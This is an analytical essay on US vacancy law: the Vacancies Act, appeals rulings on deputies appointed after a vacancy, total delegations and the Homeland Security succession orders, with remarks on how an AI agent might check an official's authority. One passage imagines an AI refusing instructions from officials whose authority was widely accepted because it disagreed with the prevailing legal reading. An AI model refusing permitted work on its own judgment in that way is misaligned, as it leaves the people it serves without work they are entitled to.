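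A program can check an instruction under every combination of disputed readings instead of choosing one side of each dispute in advance. The table and the first-assistant question together make five yes-or-no choices, or 32 combinations, which a computer could run almost instantly. Ortiz's instruction of June 1, 2027 passes under all of them, since she was deputy before the director resigned and nobody has nominated her. Many real vacancies are probably just as simple. When the results differ, the program could report which reading changes the result. A lawyer would then have a precise question to answer, but the report wouldn't settle whom the agent should obey in the meantime.

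### Where the wording runs out

Clear drafting can settle some of these disputes. The statute on inspectors general defines the first assistant as the person in that job on the day before the vacancy, so someone who arrives later clearly does not qualify. The Vacancies Act has no such definition. In a 2026 dissent that the Department of Justice quotes, Judge Park of the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reduced the rule to three conditions that would be very easy to code: there is a vacancy, there is a first assistant, and the time limit has not passed. But Miller and other appeals judges concluded from the same statute that the first assistant must also have been in place when the vacancy began. The Supreme Court was due to consider the government's petition on December 4, 2026, according to *Supreme Court to Weigh Chattah's Fight to Lead Nevada Prosecutors* (Sheehan, 2026). A ruling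 would let a programmer settle that line of step 3.

The Act's wording cannot settle a constitutional challenge. Presidents have sometimes claimed a power to appoint acting officials without relying on any statute. The courts that have considered the merits of this claim have rejected it so far, but appeals continue. If a higher court accepted it, the procedure could return NO for someone who was serving lawfully.

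Constitutional limits could also make a YES wrong. Some litigants have argued that very long acting service violates the Appointments Clause, even when the statute sets no time limit. Courts have rejected several of these challenges. The Office of Legal Counsel usually takes a generous view of the President's options, but in 1977 it advised that an acting budget director could not serve indefinitely and that the President had to nominate someone "within a reasonable time". It did not specify a number of days.

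## Court rulings on deputies appointed after the vacancy

The Vacancies Act passes a vacant office to "the first assistant to the office", but its wording leaves open whether this means only the deputy in place when the vacancy arose or also someone who becomes deputy months later. If later deputies count, an Attorney General can make almost anyone an acting US attorney by appointing them deputy.

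Between December 2025 and August 2026, three federal appeals courts held that a deputy appointed after a vacancy arises does not automatically become the acting official. Eight of the nine judges who heard the cases agreed. But for most of the previous 25 years, the Justice Department and GAO, Congress's audit agency, had both taken the opposite position.

### The Nevada appointments

Jason Frierson, Nevada's last confirmed US attorney, resigned on January 17, 2025. His first assistant, Sue Fahami, automatically became acting US attorney. Attorney General Pam Bondi then appointed Sigal Chattah interim US attorney from April 1. That appointment could last until July 30, after which Nevada's federal judges could choose someone to fill the vacancy.

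On July 28, 192 days after Frierson left, Chattah gave up the interim post and became first assistant, writing that she looked forward to continuing to lead the office. Bondi stated in the designation order that Chattah would have authority to act as US attorney "upon a vacancy in that office", although the office had lacked a confirmed holder since Frierson left. Sutherland points out that the move in effect stopped the judges from replacing her.

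The office continued to charge people, including Devonte Jackson, who was accused of robbing an armoured truck of $327,620. An assistant US attorney, a career-level prosecutor, signed each disputed indictment, but the signature block also listed Chattah as "Acting United States Attorney". Jackson and other defendants asked the court to dismiss the charges or remove Chattah from their cases.

David Campbell, a judge brought in from Arizona, removed Chattah on September 30, 2025 but let the charges stand. He acknowledged that the Act does "not explicitly say" that a first assistant must have been in place when the vacancy began, but found that its text, structure and history implied it. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for Nevada and other western states, unanimously upheld the removal on August 17, 2026, in *United States v. Jackson* (Miller, 2026).

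### The Ninth Circuit's reasoning

Miller starts with the word "shall" in the rule that if an officer "dies, resigns, or is otherwise unable to perform" the duties, the first assistant "shall perform" them temporarily. The Supreme Court described this succession as automatic in *NLRB v. SW General* (2017). Miller infers that it happens at the moment the vacancy arises and can elevate only the person who is first assistant at that moment.

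Miller also relies on the word "the" in "the first assistant". The provisions that let the President choose someone else use "a" or "an", which suggests a group of candidates, while "the" suggests one person. This argument is fairly weak because an office normally has one first assistant at a time, so "the first assistant" would be the natural wording even if the job could change hands during the vacancy.

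The argument also involves the 210-day limit on acting service, which runs from the date of the vacancy. Miller thought it made little sense for an "automatic" succession to occur 192 days after the event that triggered it. The Department of Justice replies that Congress tied the limit to the vacancy so that an administration couldn't restart it by changing acting officials. That explanation works equally well whether or not later deputies are eligible, so the time limit does little to settle the question.

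The Act provides two other routes to acting service, one for officials confirmed to another post and one for senior agency employees, and only the President can use them. Miller's strongest argument is that the conditions on these routes would rarely matter if an agency head could install a new first assistant who then took over. The agency head would have a freer choice than the Act gives the President.

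The history of the senior-employee route supports this reading. Congress added the route in case deputies' posts were empty after a change of administration. According to the committee's report on the earlier bill, if there was no first assistant, nobody could act until the President chose a confirmed official. As Miller points out, this would not have been a problem if agency heads could simply appoint new deputies.

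### New Jersey and New York

The Justice Department used much the same sequence of appointments in two other districts:

| District and appointee | Confirmed US attorney left | Interim service began | Became first assistant | Days after vacancy | Appeals ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, Alina Habba | January 8, 2025 | March 28, 2025 | July 24, 2025 | 197 | December 1, 2025 |
| Nevada, Sigal Chattah | January 17, 2025 | April 1, 2025 | July 28, 2025 | 192 | August 17, 2026 |
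| Northern New York, John Sarcone | February 17, 2025 | March 17, 2025 | July 15, 2025 | 148 | August 21, 2026 |

In all three cases, the courts also rejected the government's argument that the Attorney General had delegated the office's powers to the appointee.

The Third Circuit's *United States v. Giraud* (2025) was the first of the appeals rulings. The court admitted that the first-assistant provision, read alone, does not seem to specify when the deputy must have been in place, though Miller later called the Act unambiguous. The Third Circuit relied more on how the provision fits with the rest of the Act and with section 546, the statute on interim US attorneys.

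On the government's reading, the Attorney General could choose an acting US attorney as freely as an interim one, and the acting one would have a longer time limit. The court saw little point in section 546's 120-day limit if the government could avoid it so easily. This argument is particularly strong for US attorneys, but it wouldn't apply to most other federal offices, which section 546 doesn't cover.

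Habba also faced the bar on nominees, because President Trump had nominated her on June 30, 2025. He withdrew the nomination on July 24, the day she became first assistant. The bar applies if the President "submits a nomination", and the government argued that the present tense limits the bar to current nominees. It said any other reading would amount to a lifetime ban.

The Third Circuit disagreed, reasoning that submitting a nomination is a single act that a later withdrawal doesn't undo. The court held that the bar lasts for the vacancy in question, so Habba could serve in a later one. It also noted that the government's reading would allow someone the Senate had rejected for the permanent job to run the office as its acting head.

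*SW General* applied the bar to all three kinds of acting official but didn't settle whether it still applies after the nomination ends. The case concerned the acting general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, who had stayed in the post after President Obama nominated him for it. His nomination was no longer pending by the time of the disputed action, but the Board hadn't argued that this mattered, so the justices assumed that it didn't. One of the New Jersey defendants cited *SW General* as if it had decided the point. The Third Circuit agreed with his conclusion but said the case didn't support it. An AI searching for precedents could easily make the defendant's mistake.

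The nominee bar would have made Habba ineligible even if deputies appointed after the vacancy could serve as acting officials. It didn't apply to Chattah or Sarcone, because the President had not nominated either of them.

The Second Circuit's *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* (2026) concerned John Sarcone, whose interim appointment ended on July 14, 2025. The judges of the Northern District of New York declined to appoint anyone. The Justice Department then moved the first assistant, Daniel Hanlon, to another job and made Sarcone first assistant. According to the paperwork, he was appointed so that he could serve as acting US attorney for 210 days.

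On August 5 the New York Attorney General's office received two grand jury subpoenas for documents about its lawsuits against the National Rifle Association and Donald Trump. Sarcone had obtained the subpoenas as acting US attorney. The office challenged his authority and won in the trial court and then, by two votes to one, in the Second Circuit. The Second Circuit ruled more than a year after the subpoenas arrived. By then the government accepted that the 210-day limit had run out, so even under the government's reading of the law, Sarcone could no longer be acting US attorney.

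The Second Circuit majority compares the first assistant to the Vice President, who becomes President if the President dies. If there is no Vice President at that moment, the Speaker of the House is next in line, and someone who becomes Vice President later has no claim. The majority also suggests that Congress might trust an existing deputy more than a new one because the existing deputy got the job for reasons unrelated to the vacancy, while an administration that appoints a deputy afterwards is choosing who will run the office.

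The government had said that the President would still need the other two routes if he wanted to keep the current first assistant in that job. The majority replied that he wouldn't need them under the government's reading, because the administration could briefly move the first assistant aside, give the title to its preferred candidate, and return the original deputy to the job once that candidate had become acting head. An AI that strictly followed the government's reading would have to accept that candidate as acting head.

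### Judge Park's dissent

Judge Park, dissenting in the New York case, thought the Second Circuit majority had added its own requirement to the Act. The phrase "is otherwise unable to perform" describes a condition that can last for months. If an officer falls ill and recovers, the acting official has to step aside, and Park found no other words in the Act that produce this result. The majority, like Miller, read the phrase in light of "dies" and "resigns", which both describe momentary events.

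The same opening phrase also applies to the President's other two options, which everyone agrees he can use long after a vacancy begins. The majority explained the difference by saying that the first assistant "shall" take over, while the President "may" choose someone else. Park replied that another section uses the same phrase and then provides that the office "shall remain vacant". An office can't remain vacant for only an instant, so "shall" doesn't have to refer to a single moment.

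In Park's best hypothetical, Hanlon, the original first assistant in New York, is still in that post when Sarcone's interim appointment ends in July. If the provision operated only once, when the US attorney left in February, Hanlon could not become acting US attorney again. But the New York Attorney General's lawyers conceded at the hearing that he would. Park takes this to show that the provision continues to operate throughout the vacancy, in which case nothing in its wording excludes a new first assistant.

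The majority doesn't discuss this example. It could have answered that the Act identifies one eligible deputy when the vacancy begins and lets that person return if an interim appointment ends. But the opinion doesn't state this, so a programmer would have to decide what happens to the original deputy.

### The government's case

The Department of Justice builds on Park's dissent in its petition asking the Supreme Court to review the Nevada ruling. One of its main arguments relies on the words "to the office". The earlier vacancy statute referred to the departing officer's deputy as "his first assistant", and a draft of the 1998 bill used "first assistant of such officer", which Congress changed to "first assistant to the office of such officer". Chattah had never been Frierson's first assistant, but the department says she was certainly first assistant to the office.

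Senator Fred Thompson, the Act's main author, said the change was meant to "depersonalize" the first assistant. The Second Circuit suggests that Congress wanted to remove the word "his" and to match nearby provisions, which refer to offices. The first explanation is weak because the draft had already removed "his". Miller's better answer is that, two sentences after the "depersonalize" remark, Thompson said the new wording was not intended to alter the case law on what "first assistant" meant. The government didn't dispute that, when the Act passed, there were no examples of anyone appointing a first assistant after a vacancy had begun.

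Both sides also cite Senator Joseph Lieberman, who complained that under the draft a deputy could apparently take over only if already in place when the vacancy arose. Lieberman supported the final bill, and the government thinks the new words "to the office" met his objection. The Second Circuit thinks the new route for senior employees met it, because Lieberman specifically praised that route. Park points out that Lieberman had several concerns and never said the route had resolved them all. The record favours the courts somewhat, but it is harder to interpret because Lieberman did not mention the new wording.

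The department also relies on the present tense. An officer "is" unable to serve, and the first assistant "shall perform" the duties, for as long as the vacancy lasts. When Congress wanted eligibility to depend on the time before a vacancy, it said so expressly, as it did for senior employees, nominees and, in a separate statute, the first assistants to inspectors general.

The petition gives an example in which a biological attack kills the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The principal deputy director takes over and then dies too. The government's reading would make the next person in line first assistant, able to take charge at once, while under Miller's reading nobody takes charge until the President chooses someone. This is a drawback of the courts' rule, though a President could reduce the risk by issuing a succession order in advance.

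The department argues that the other routes would not be redundant, because Presidents would still need them. The deputies to the Attorney General and to many cabinet secretaries require Senate confirmation, so nobody can simply install new ones. The department cites an announcement from the first day of President Trump's second term, when he used the other two routes 31 times. But that announcement covered acting cabinet and cabinet-level posts, where the deputy usually needs confirmation. It is weak evidence of whether the routes would matter for offices such as US attorney, where the Attorney General can freely choose the deputy.

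The department is more persuasive when it points out a loophole in the courts' rule. An administration that knows an officer is about to leave could appoint its favourite as first assistant one minute before the departure. That person would then take over, even without Senate confirmation or any experience at the agency. The loophole doesn't help a new President whose predecessor's officials have already gone, but it means the courts' reading protects the Senate's role less than their opinions suggest. An AI checking such an appointment might need to know the times of the appointment and the departure as well as the dates.

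Presidents of both parties have relied on deputies appointed after a vacancy to serve as acting officials. The Justice Department lists 31 examples of its own since the George W. Bush administration and thinks the true number is higher. Those from the start of the Biden administration include the acting Deputy Attorney General, the acting Solicitor General and the acting heads of the criminal and civil divisions.

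Miller found the evidence of practice unpersuasive in the Nevada appeal, where the government had offered only three examples. In *SW General* the government had pointed to 112 nominations over 19 years, and the Supreme Court still refused to infer that Congress had accepted the government's reading. The longer list in the New York case better supports the claim that the practice was common, but it is weaker evidence of what Congress meant in 1998 because none of the examples dates from the first few years after the Act passed.

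The department's most practical concern is the next change of President. Outgoing officials and their first assistants typically resign together before noon on January 20. The new administration then has few confirmed officials it can assign to vacant posts, and the senior employees who remain may not support its policies. Confirmation can also be slow. Park notes that the Senate confirmed no US attorneys in the first nine months of Trump's second term, and only 31 for the 94 districts by the end of 2025.

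The Second Circuit answered that Congress had considered how much flexibility a new President needs and had provided the other two routes. This reasonably answers the legal question, but the practical problem remains. If the rulings stand, the next administration will probably have to rely more on career employees in its first months or ask Congress to change the Act.

### How official advice changed

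The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel first addressed the question in 1999, in guidance on the new Act. It advised that the "better understanding" was that a person must be first assistant when the vacancy occurs. GAO agreed on February 23, 2001, and wanted acting officials to produce dated documents showing that they had become first assistant before the vacancy. An AI could do this check fairly easily, since it mostly involves comparing two dates.

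Later in 2001 the Office of Legal Counsel reversed itself in an opinion on the acting Associate Attorney General. The office said it had given its 1999 answer without analyzing the Act's text or structure. GAO adopted the new position on December 7, less than ten months after endorsing the old one. According to Miller, GAO did no independent analysis before adopting it.

This weakens one of the government's better arguments, which is that the department's view can't be a power grab by the executive branch because GAO, which works for Congress, agreed with it. If GAO simply followed the Office of Legal Counsel, both agencies' advice rests on the same legal reasoning, and an AI that counted them as independent sources would be too confident in their answer.

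The Office of Legal Counsel made two main arguments in its 2001 opinion. One was about the words "to the office". The other was about a clause in the nominee bar that covers people who had not been first assistant in the year before the vacancy. The Office assumed that the bar applied only to first assistants. If first assistants had to be in place when the vacancy began, this clause would never apply to anyone, so the Office concluded that deputies appointed after the vacancy must be eligible.

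*SW General* refuted this argument in 2017 by holding that the bar also covers confirmed officials and senior employees. Many of them have never been first assistant, so the clause has a purpose even if later deputies are ineligible. A careful reader could have noticed then that half the reasoning behind the official advice had failed. The Office of Legal Counsel nevertheless kept its position, and GAO still gave the same answer on its website in 2025.

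### What a careful reader would have concluded

In 2000, a careful reader would have concluded that a deputy appointed after the vacancy could not become the acting head. The Office of Legal Counsel had said so in 1999, the Senate committee's report supported that view, and no established practice contradicted it. The 1999 advice was brief, but the reader had little reason to expect a reversal.

By 2010 the same reader would probably have reached the opposite conclusion. For almost nine years, the Office of Legal Counsel and GAO had accepted that deputies appointed after a vacancy could serve as acting officials, and administrations of both parties had appointed such deputies. David Barron became the Office of Legal Counsel's principal deputy while its top post was vacant, then led the office as an acting official under President Obama. An AI that studied the Act and disagreed with this reading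 might have refused instructions from officials whose authority almost nobody else questioned.

Congress did not change the first-assistant provision between those dates. A court interpreting a statute normally decides what the words have meant since they became law. If the three appeals courts are right, the reader in 2000 had the correct answer, and the reader in 2010 got it wrong by following the best official advice available.

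In January 2026, federal trial courts in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware were bound by a Third Circuit ruling that a deputy appointed after the vacancy could not serve as the acting official. No appeals court had decided the question for Nevada or New York, but by the end of August the same rule applied in the circuits covering those states. Trial courts in Virginia and New Mexico, which are outside all three circuits, had also rejected similar, though not always identical, attempts to extend temporary appointments. Another court would therefore probably rule the same way, although the Justice Department still disagrees.

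The Supreme Court could change the answer again. The Department of Justice has filed a second petition, in the New York case, raising the same questions as its Nevada petition. It would prefer that the Court hear the Nevada case, because the New York grand jury has been discharged, which could complicate review. It did not petition in the New Jersey case, because a court had since appointed a US attorney there. The department can point to a conflict between appeals courts over delegation, but not over deputies appointed after the vacancy, since no appeals court has adopted its view on them.

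The justices were due to consider both petitions on December 4, 2026. If they decline to hear the cases, the existing rulings will remain binding in their own circuits and the question will stay open elsewhere. If they agree to hear one, it could be months before an AI agent has a single national rule to apply.

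## Delegation and succession orders in court

The Justice Department relied on delegated powers as well as its reading of "first assistant". On the day Sigal Chattah became first assistant in Nevada, the Attorney General also made her a "Special Attorney" with power to conduct any legal proceeding that a US attorney could. Alina Habba in New Jersey and John Sarcone in northern New York received similar orders. The government argued that even if the three could not be acting US attorneys, they could still run the same offices with powers delegated by the Attorney General.

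An AI agent asked to check these prosecutors' authority could have read a genuine order signed by the Attorney General. Three appeals courts held that such an order was not enough. In earlier disputes at the Homeland Security and Interior departments, courts also rejected officials whose authority rested on signed paperwork. Some defects were visible in the orders themselves, while others could be found only by comparing an order with older documents.

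### Orders that delegated everything

The Attorney General usually assigns special attorneys to high-profile investigations or to prosecutions that cross district lines. Federal law lets the Attorney General direct them to conduct any kind of legal proceeding that US attorneys may conduct. The government relied on this law and on the Attorney General's general power to delegate.

Chattah's order used the broad statutory wording and did not limit her to particular cases or duties. Sarcone's letter gave him the same powers for an "indefinite" period. He then told the district's chief judge that he was serving as acting US attorney "indefinitely", although the Vacancies Act normally limits acting service to 210 days.

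The Act's exclusivity clause, section 3347, is an obstacle to this arrangement. It makes the Act "the exclusive means for temporarily authorizing an acting official" to perform the duties of a Senate-confirmed office. It makes exceptions for recess appointments and for statutes that expressly let the President, a court or a department head designate someone to fill a specified office temporarily, such as section 546 on interim US attorneys. But under section 3347(b), a statute giving an agency head general authority to delegate duties does not qualify for this exception, and the Attorney General's delegation powers are general in this sense.

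*United States of America v. Julien Giraud, Jr* (2025), the Third Circuit ruling that removed Habba, starts from the Act's description of an acting official as someone who temporarily performs the functions and duties of the office. Habba was performing all of them, so the court treated her as an acting official whatever her title. The government had told the judges that her authority was "coextensive and coterminous" with a US attorney's and had no time limit. The government also accepted that, on its reading, the exclusivity clause would do little more than stop her from using the word "Acting".

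The Second Circuit likewise held that the question "turns on function, not form". Otherwise, the Attorney General could pick any lawyer to run a US attorney's office for an entire presidential term without a Senate vote. The government had also argued that Chattah held delegated powers as first assistant. Miller replied that the Justice Department created that title by regulation in 1999, and that it serves only to identify who takes over when the office is vacant. Since Chattah could not take over, the title gave her no additional powers.

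An AI agent reading one of these orders could have seen that the delegation was total, but not that it was unlawful, because that also depended on the office being vacant. The Department of Justice points out that if Nevada had a confirmed US attorney, the Attorney General could still order every federal prosecutor there to report to Chattah and ignore the US attorney's views. The exclusivity clause would not apply, because there would be no vacancy to fill. An agent would therefore also need to know that the office was vacant, which in this case was easy to find out.

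The agent would also have needed to know how courts read the clause. Before December 2025, only one appeals court had addressed how the clause affects delegated powers, and it had sided with the government.

### Why the Federal Circuit accepted a delegation

That ruling was *Arthrex v. Smith & Nephew* (2022), from the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals nationwide. After the Supreme Court's 2021 decision on patent judges, Arthrex, a medical device company, asked the director of the patent office to review a ruling against it. But the posts of director and deputy director were vacant. The Commissioner for Patents, whom the Senate had not confirmed, was exercising the director's "non-exclusive functions and duties" and denied the request.

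Arthrex argued that the Vacancies Act barred the commissioner from deciding requests for review. The Federal Circuit disagreed, relying on section 3348, which deals with the consequences of unlawful service. That section defines a "function or duty" as one that the law requires a particular officer, "and only that officer", to perform. The court applied this definition to the whole Act. On that reading, the Act restricts only duties the officer cannot delegate, and the director could delegate these decisions.

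The Second, Third and Ninth Circuits declined to follow this reasoning, because section 3348 limits its definition to "this section". The exclusivity clause is in section 3347 and doesn't distinguish between duties an officer can and can't delegate. I think the three courts have the better reading, because Congress could have written one definition for the entire Act and chose not to.

It is harder to tell whether the patent office's arrangement would survive under their approach. The order behind it dated from 2016, years before the vacancy, and named a post instead of a person, so nobody had written it to install a favoured candidate. But the exclusivity clause has no exception for orders written in advance, and the commissioner had taken on every duty the director could legally delegate.

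Because courts disagree, the answer can depend on which court hears the case. If the patent office delegated a vacant post's powers today, the Federal Circuit would probably uphold a decision made under that delegation in a patent appeal, but a federal court in New Jersey would reject a similar delegation to a prosecutor. An agent checking a delegation order would need to know where someone could challenge the resulting decision, and that information normally wouldn't be in the order.

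### Acting officials and delegates

The Department of Justice wants the Supreme Court to distinguish between acting officials and delegates. An acting official takes over the office and can do everything its regular holder could. A delegate stays in another job and can use only the powers delegated to them, which can't include duties the law reserves for the office-holder.

The department's example is the head of its civil rights division, who must personally certify certain federal civil-rights prosecutions unless a more senior official does so. A lawful acting head could sign the certificate, but a deputy running the division with delegated powers could not. Similarly, an acting agency head may appoint inferior officers, but someone who only exercises the agency head's delegated powers may not.

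This is a real difference, and an AI could check it if it had a list of duties that officials can't delegate. But the government argued in the Nevada case that a US attorney has no such duties. Miller therefore found the distinction "meaningless" there, because a delegate who held every delegable power would hold every power of the office. Even if a few duties belong to the US attorney alone, such as certifying appeals against orders that suppress evidence, it would be odd for the exclusivity clause to depend on whether a delegate could perform them.

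The department's argument from practice is stronger. Brian Boynton led its civil division throughout the Biden administration. After his time as acting head expired, he continued as principal deputy and authorized lawsuits, briefs and personnel decisions. Steven Bradbury similarly led the Office of Legal Counsel for 25 months under President George W. Bush. In 2008, GAO approved Bradbury's service because he performed only duties that the law allowed others to perform.

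The Second Circuit said its ruling would not end this kind of service, because agency heads can still delegate "a vast universe" of functions from vacant offices. The earlier cases it distinguished involved much narrower powers, such as deciding whether to recognise an Indian tribe. This offers only limited reassurance to someone in Boynton's position, because a principal deputy who runs an entire division for years looks a lot like its head, and the court did not explain how such a person would pass its test.

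The department's best example is the Deputy Attorney General. Under a standing delegation from 1985, the deputy has all of the Attorney General's powers except those the Attorney General must exercise personally. The deputy's powers include those of every US attorney. When a US attorney's post is vacant and no acting official can lawfully serve, the deputy still has all of that office's delegable powers, but nobody calls the deputy the de facto US attorney.

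The Second Circuit's test, which is whether someone "functionally occupies" the vacant office, offers a possible answer. The Deputy Attorney General supervises the whole department and doesn't normally run a local prosecutor's office from day to day. But applying the test requires knowing what the person does as well as what the documents allow. A program that checked only for total delegations would wrongly flag the Deputy Attorney General in every district with a vacancy.

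The New York case also shows why an agent should note which authority a sender claims. Sarcone obtained his two subpoenas solely as "Acting United States Attorney" and never mentioned his special attorney post. The Second Circuit thought a narrow delegation to conduct those investigations might well have been lawful, but it refused to uphold the subpoenas just because someone could have issued them properly in another way. An agent that looked for any possible legal basis for an instruction, instead of checking the one the sender relied on, would have been more lenient than the court.

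### How much delegation is too much

None of the three appeals courts decided how much of a vacant office's power one person may receive. Miller wrote that nothing in Chattah's order suggested she had received only a share, "even a large share", of the US attorney's powers, and he left more limited delegations for another case. The Second Circuit declined to say when a partial delegation goes too far. The Third Circuit suggested that dividing the powers among several people might be lawful, because it might not create a de facto US attorney. The government had called that idea absurd and asked why the number of people should matter.

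Within weeks, the government tried something similar in New Jersey. After Habba stepped down in December 2025, the Justice Department put three people in charge of the office: Philip Lamparello, a senior counsel; Ari Fontecchio, an executive assistant US attorney; and Jordan Fox, a special attorney (Washington Examiner, *Judge disqualifies Trump-appointed leadership in New Jersey US attorney's office*, 2026). Each took charge of different divisions (Joey Fox, *Judge says Trump admin's tripartite U.S. Attorney structure is unlawful*, 2026).

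Two defendants, Raheel Naviwala and Daniel Torres, asked the trial court to remove the three leaders and dismiss the charges. Lamparello was one of the lawyers named on the government's reply, the *Consolidated Brief Opposing Motions to Disqualify Government Counsel and Dismiss Superseding Indictments* (Blanche, Lamparello and Coyne, 2026), so he was helping to defend his own authority. On March 9, 2026, Matthew Brann, the judge who had first disqualified Habba, barred all three from prosecuting Naviwala or supervising his prosecution, but did not dismiss the indictment (*United States of America v. Raheel Naviwala*, Brann, 2026).

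The government also conceded in that case that it knew of no earlier case about a special attorney whose delegated powers matched those of an entire Senate-confirmed office. The Second Circuit later quoted this concession.

Under Brann's ruling, splitting the job three ways doesn't automatically satisfy the Act. The ruling is a trial court decision, so it doesn't bind other judges, and the Second and Ninth Circuits left the question open five months later. No court has given a percentage or a list of powers that a programmer could use as a threshold.

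An AI agent inside the New Jersey office would also have had difficulty assessing the arrangement. An agent working in one division might have seen only the papers putting that division's leader in charge of part of the office, which would have looked like the kind of limited delegation the Third Circuit had said might be lawful. To find the problem, the agent would have had to collect the papers for all three leaders and notice that together they covered the vacant job.

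The earlier example of Lena Ortiz, the deputy director of a licensing agency, shows how strange the results can be. On October 15, 2027, her time as acting director has run out and the President has not yet nominated anyone. Suppose the agency belongs to a department whose secretary can delegate the director's powers, and the secretary signs one of these orders:

| Powers the order gives Ortiz | Likely answer |
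|---|---|
| Approving licence renewals | Lawful, if the statutes allow the director's power over renewals to be delegated |
| Every power of the director | Unlawful in the Second, Third and Ninth Circuits; lawful for delegable powers under the Federal Circuit's reasoning |
| Every power except hiring senior staff, which the secretary keeps | Unclear |

Ortiz then tells an AI agent to renew a licence. Under the narrow order, the agent can comply. Under the total order, three appeals courts would probably rule that Ortiz lacks authority to give the instruction, even though the secretary could have given her that one power separately. An agent that looked only for the word "renewals" among her delegated powers would miss the problem.

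### The Homeland Security succession orders

The outcome of the dispute over the Department of Homeland Security's leadership depended on which part of a document an outgoing secretary had changed. Unlike the Justice Department, Homeland Security had a statute that could satisfy the exclusivity clause, because it lets the secretary name further officers to take over if the deputy secretary and the under secretary for management are unavailable.

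Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen announced her resignation on April 7, 2019. The deputy secretary's post was vacant and the under secretary for management was leaving. On April 9, Nielsen signed an order changing a list called Annex A, and Kevin McAleenan, the Commissioner of Customs and Border Protection, became acting secretary. Before leaving in November, McAleenan signed another order, and Chad Wolf took over under its terms.

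The orders amended a longer document, Delegation 00106, which had separate rules for two situations:

| Situation | Rule before April 2019 | Nielsen's order, April 9, 2019 | McAleenan's order, November 8, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The secretary dies, resigns or can't perform the job | Follow the list in Executive Order 13753 | No change | Follow Annex A |
| The secretary is unavailable during a disaster or catastrophic emergency | Follow Annex A | New Annex A, with the customs commissioner third | New Annex A, with the under secretary for policy fourth |

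Nielsen had resigned, so the first row applied, but her order changed only the list used in the second row. Under the executive order, McAleenan, the customs commissioner, was seventh in line, and other confirmed officials ranked above him.

GAO concluded in August 2020 that Christopher Krebs, who led the department's cybersecurity agency, had been next in line to take over, not McAleenan. McAleenan therefore had no authority to sign the November order, and Wolf could not rely on it. Ken Cuccinelli, who was performing the deputy secretary's duties, had the same problem because his place in line also depended on a change McAleenan had made.

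The department argued that Nielsen had plainly meant McAleenan to succeed her. This was a reasonable account of her intentions, since she signed the order just before leaving and stated at the start of it that she was designating an order of succession. But she had amended the emergency list and left the resignation rule unchanged. GAO relied on the changes the order made, and federal trial judges in Maryland, California, Washington, D.C. and New York largely agreed in 2020. Several of these rulings came at an early stage, when the judges had to decide only whether the challengers were likely to win.

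The government also tried to correct the line of succession. By September 2020, Peter Gaynor, the head of the federal emergency agency, was the highest-ranking confirmed official on the executive order's list. Gaynor signed an order that would put Wolf next in line, though the department still maintained that Wolf was already the lawful acting secretary. Judge Nicholas Garaufis rejected this correction in *Batalla Vidal v. Wolf*, a November 2020 ruling on Wolf's restrictions on a programme for immigrants who arrived as children.

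Someone who read only Nielsen's order would not have found the mistake. Its stated purpose was to set the order of succession, and its list put McAleenan third, behind two posts that were empty or about to be. A reader had to open Delegation 00106 to see that, under another section, the executive order still governed succession after a resignation. An AI with both documents could do this well by inserting the amendment into the original and reading the result.

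McAleenan's November order was even more misleading when read alone. It correctly changed the resignation rule to refer to Annex A, and its new list supported Wolf's succession. Its only fault was that McAleenan had no power to sign it. But he would not have needed to change the rule in November if Annex A had already governed resignations since April, so a careful agent could have treated the change as a reason to check how McAleenan himself had got the job.

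The Ninth Circuit's *Gonzales & Gonzales Bonds v. Department of Homeland Security* (2024) arose from the same dispute but concerned ratification, meaning later approval by someone with proper authority. A bond company challenged a 2020 rule on immigration bonds that the department had issued under Wolf. The court held that the Act bans ratification only for duties that belong exclusively to one officer. Alejandro Mayorkas, the Senate-confirmed secretary who followed, could therefore approve the rule, though this did not make Wolf's succession lawful.

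Lawyers on both sides of the delegation dispute have since cited *Gonzales*. The government relies on its distinction between exclusive and delegable duties. Miller relies on another passage, which says a department head can't use a general delegation statute to choose an acting officer. The two passages are compatible because they concern different sections of the Act. An AI that retrieved only the first passage could easily conclude that the Ninth Circuit had approved total delegation, which that court rejected two years later.

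### A deputy post with nobody above it

McAleenan had signed another disputed order in June 2019, soon after the director of US Citizenship and Immigration Services resigned. The deputy, Mark Koumans, became acting director. On June 10, McAleenan appointed Ken Cuccinelli to a new post, principal deputy director, and revised the agency's succession order to make that post the first assistant. Cuccinelli then replaced Koumans as acting director.

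Asylum seekers challenged directives from Cuccinelli's tenure that gave them less time to consult someone before a crucial screening interview. In *L.M.-M. v. Cuccinelli* (2020), Judge Randolph Moss of the federal trial court in Washington, D.C. held that Cuccinelli was not lawfully serving as acting director. Moss reasoned that a "first assistant" must be an assistant to somebody. Cuccinelli had never worked under another official at the agency and never would, because the arrangement would end automatically once the President appointed a new director. Ruling on this narrower ground, Moss did not have to decide whether a deputy appointed after a vacancy can ever take over.

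This defect was largely visible in the succession order, which put a new post at the top of the list and was set to expire when a permanent director arrived. Anyone who also knew that the director had already left could see that the "deputy" would be in charge from the first day and would lose that position once there was a director to assist. An AI could have noticed this, but it would still have had to decide that the word "assistant" required a real subordinate role. A program that only searched for "first assistant" would have accepted the order because it used the correct statutory label.

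Moss's ruling came five months before GAO's decision on McAleenan. If McAleenan was never lawfully acting secretary, he also lacked the secretary's authority to create the new post or revise the succession order. Nothing in the June order indicated this second problem.

### William Perry Pendley at the Bureau of Land Management

The Bureau of Land Management, which manages about a tenth of the land in the United States, had no confirmed director after January 2017. On July 29, 2019, Interior Secretary David Bernhardt delegated the director's authority to William Perry Pendley, the bureau's deputy director for policy and programs. Bernhardt renewed the delegation several times. Pendley's title described him as exercising the authority of the director, and the department denied that he was acting director.

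Montana's governor, Steve Bullock, sued. In *Bullock v. Bureau of Land Management* (2020), Judge Brian Morris found that Pendley had served unlawfully as acting director for 424 days and barred him from continuing. Morris rejected the idea that a different title could exempt Pendley from the Act. The three appeals courts applied much the same reasoning to prosecutors five or six years later.

Bernhardt's orders included a sentence withholding any duties that the law required the director alone to perform. Miller calls this kind of sentence a "boilerplate limitation" and observes that Chattah's order lacked even this. The court ruled against Pendley despite the sentence. Such wording makes an order look limited even when the recipient is running the whole bureau, so a program that accepted any delegation containing it would have accepted Pendley's.

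Bernhardt's orders alone would have raised suspicion because they transferred the director's authority in general terms, but confirming the defect required other records. The vacancy was more than two years old, so the ordinary time limit had long passed. Pendley was not the deputy whom the Interior Department's manual named as first assistant. The Senate had not confirmed him to any office, and he had joined the bureau only that month, so he could not qualify through either route open to the President.

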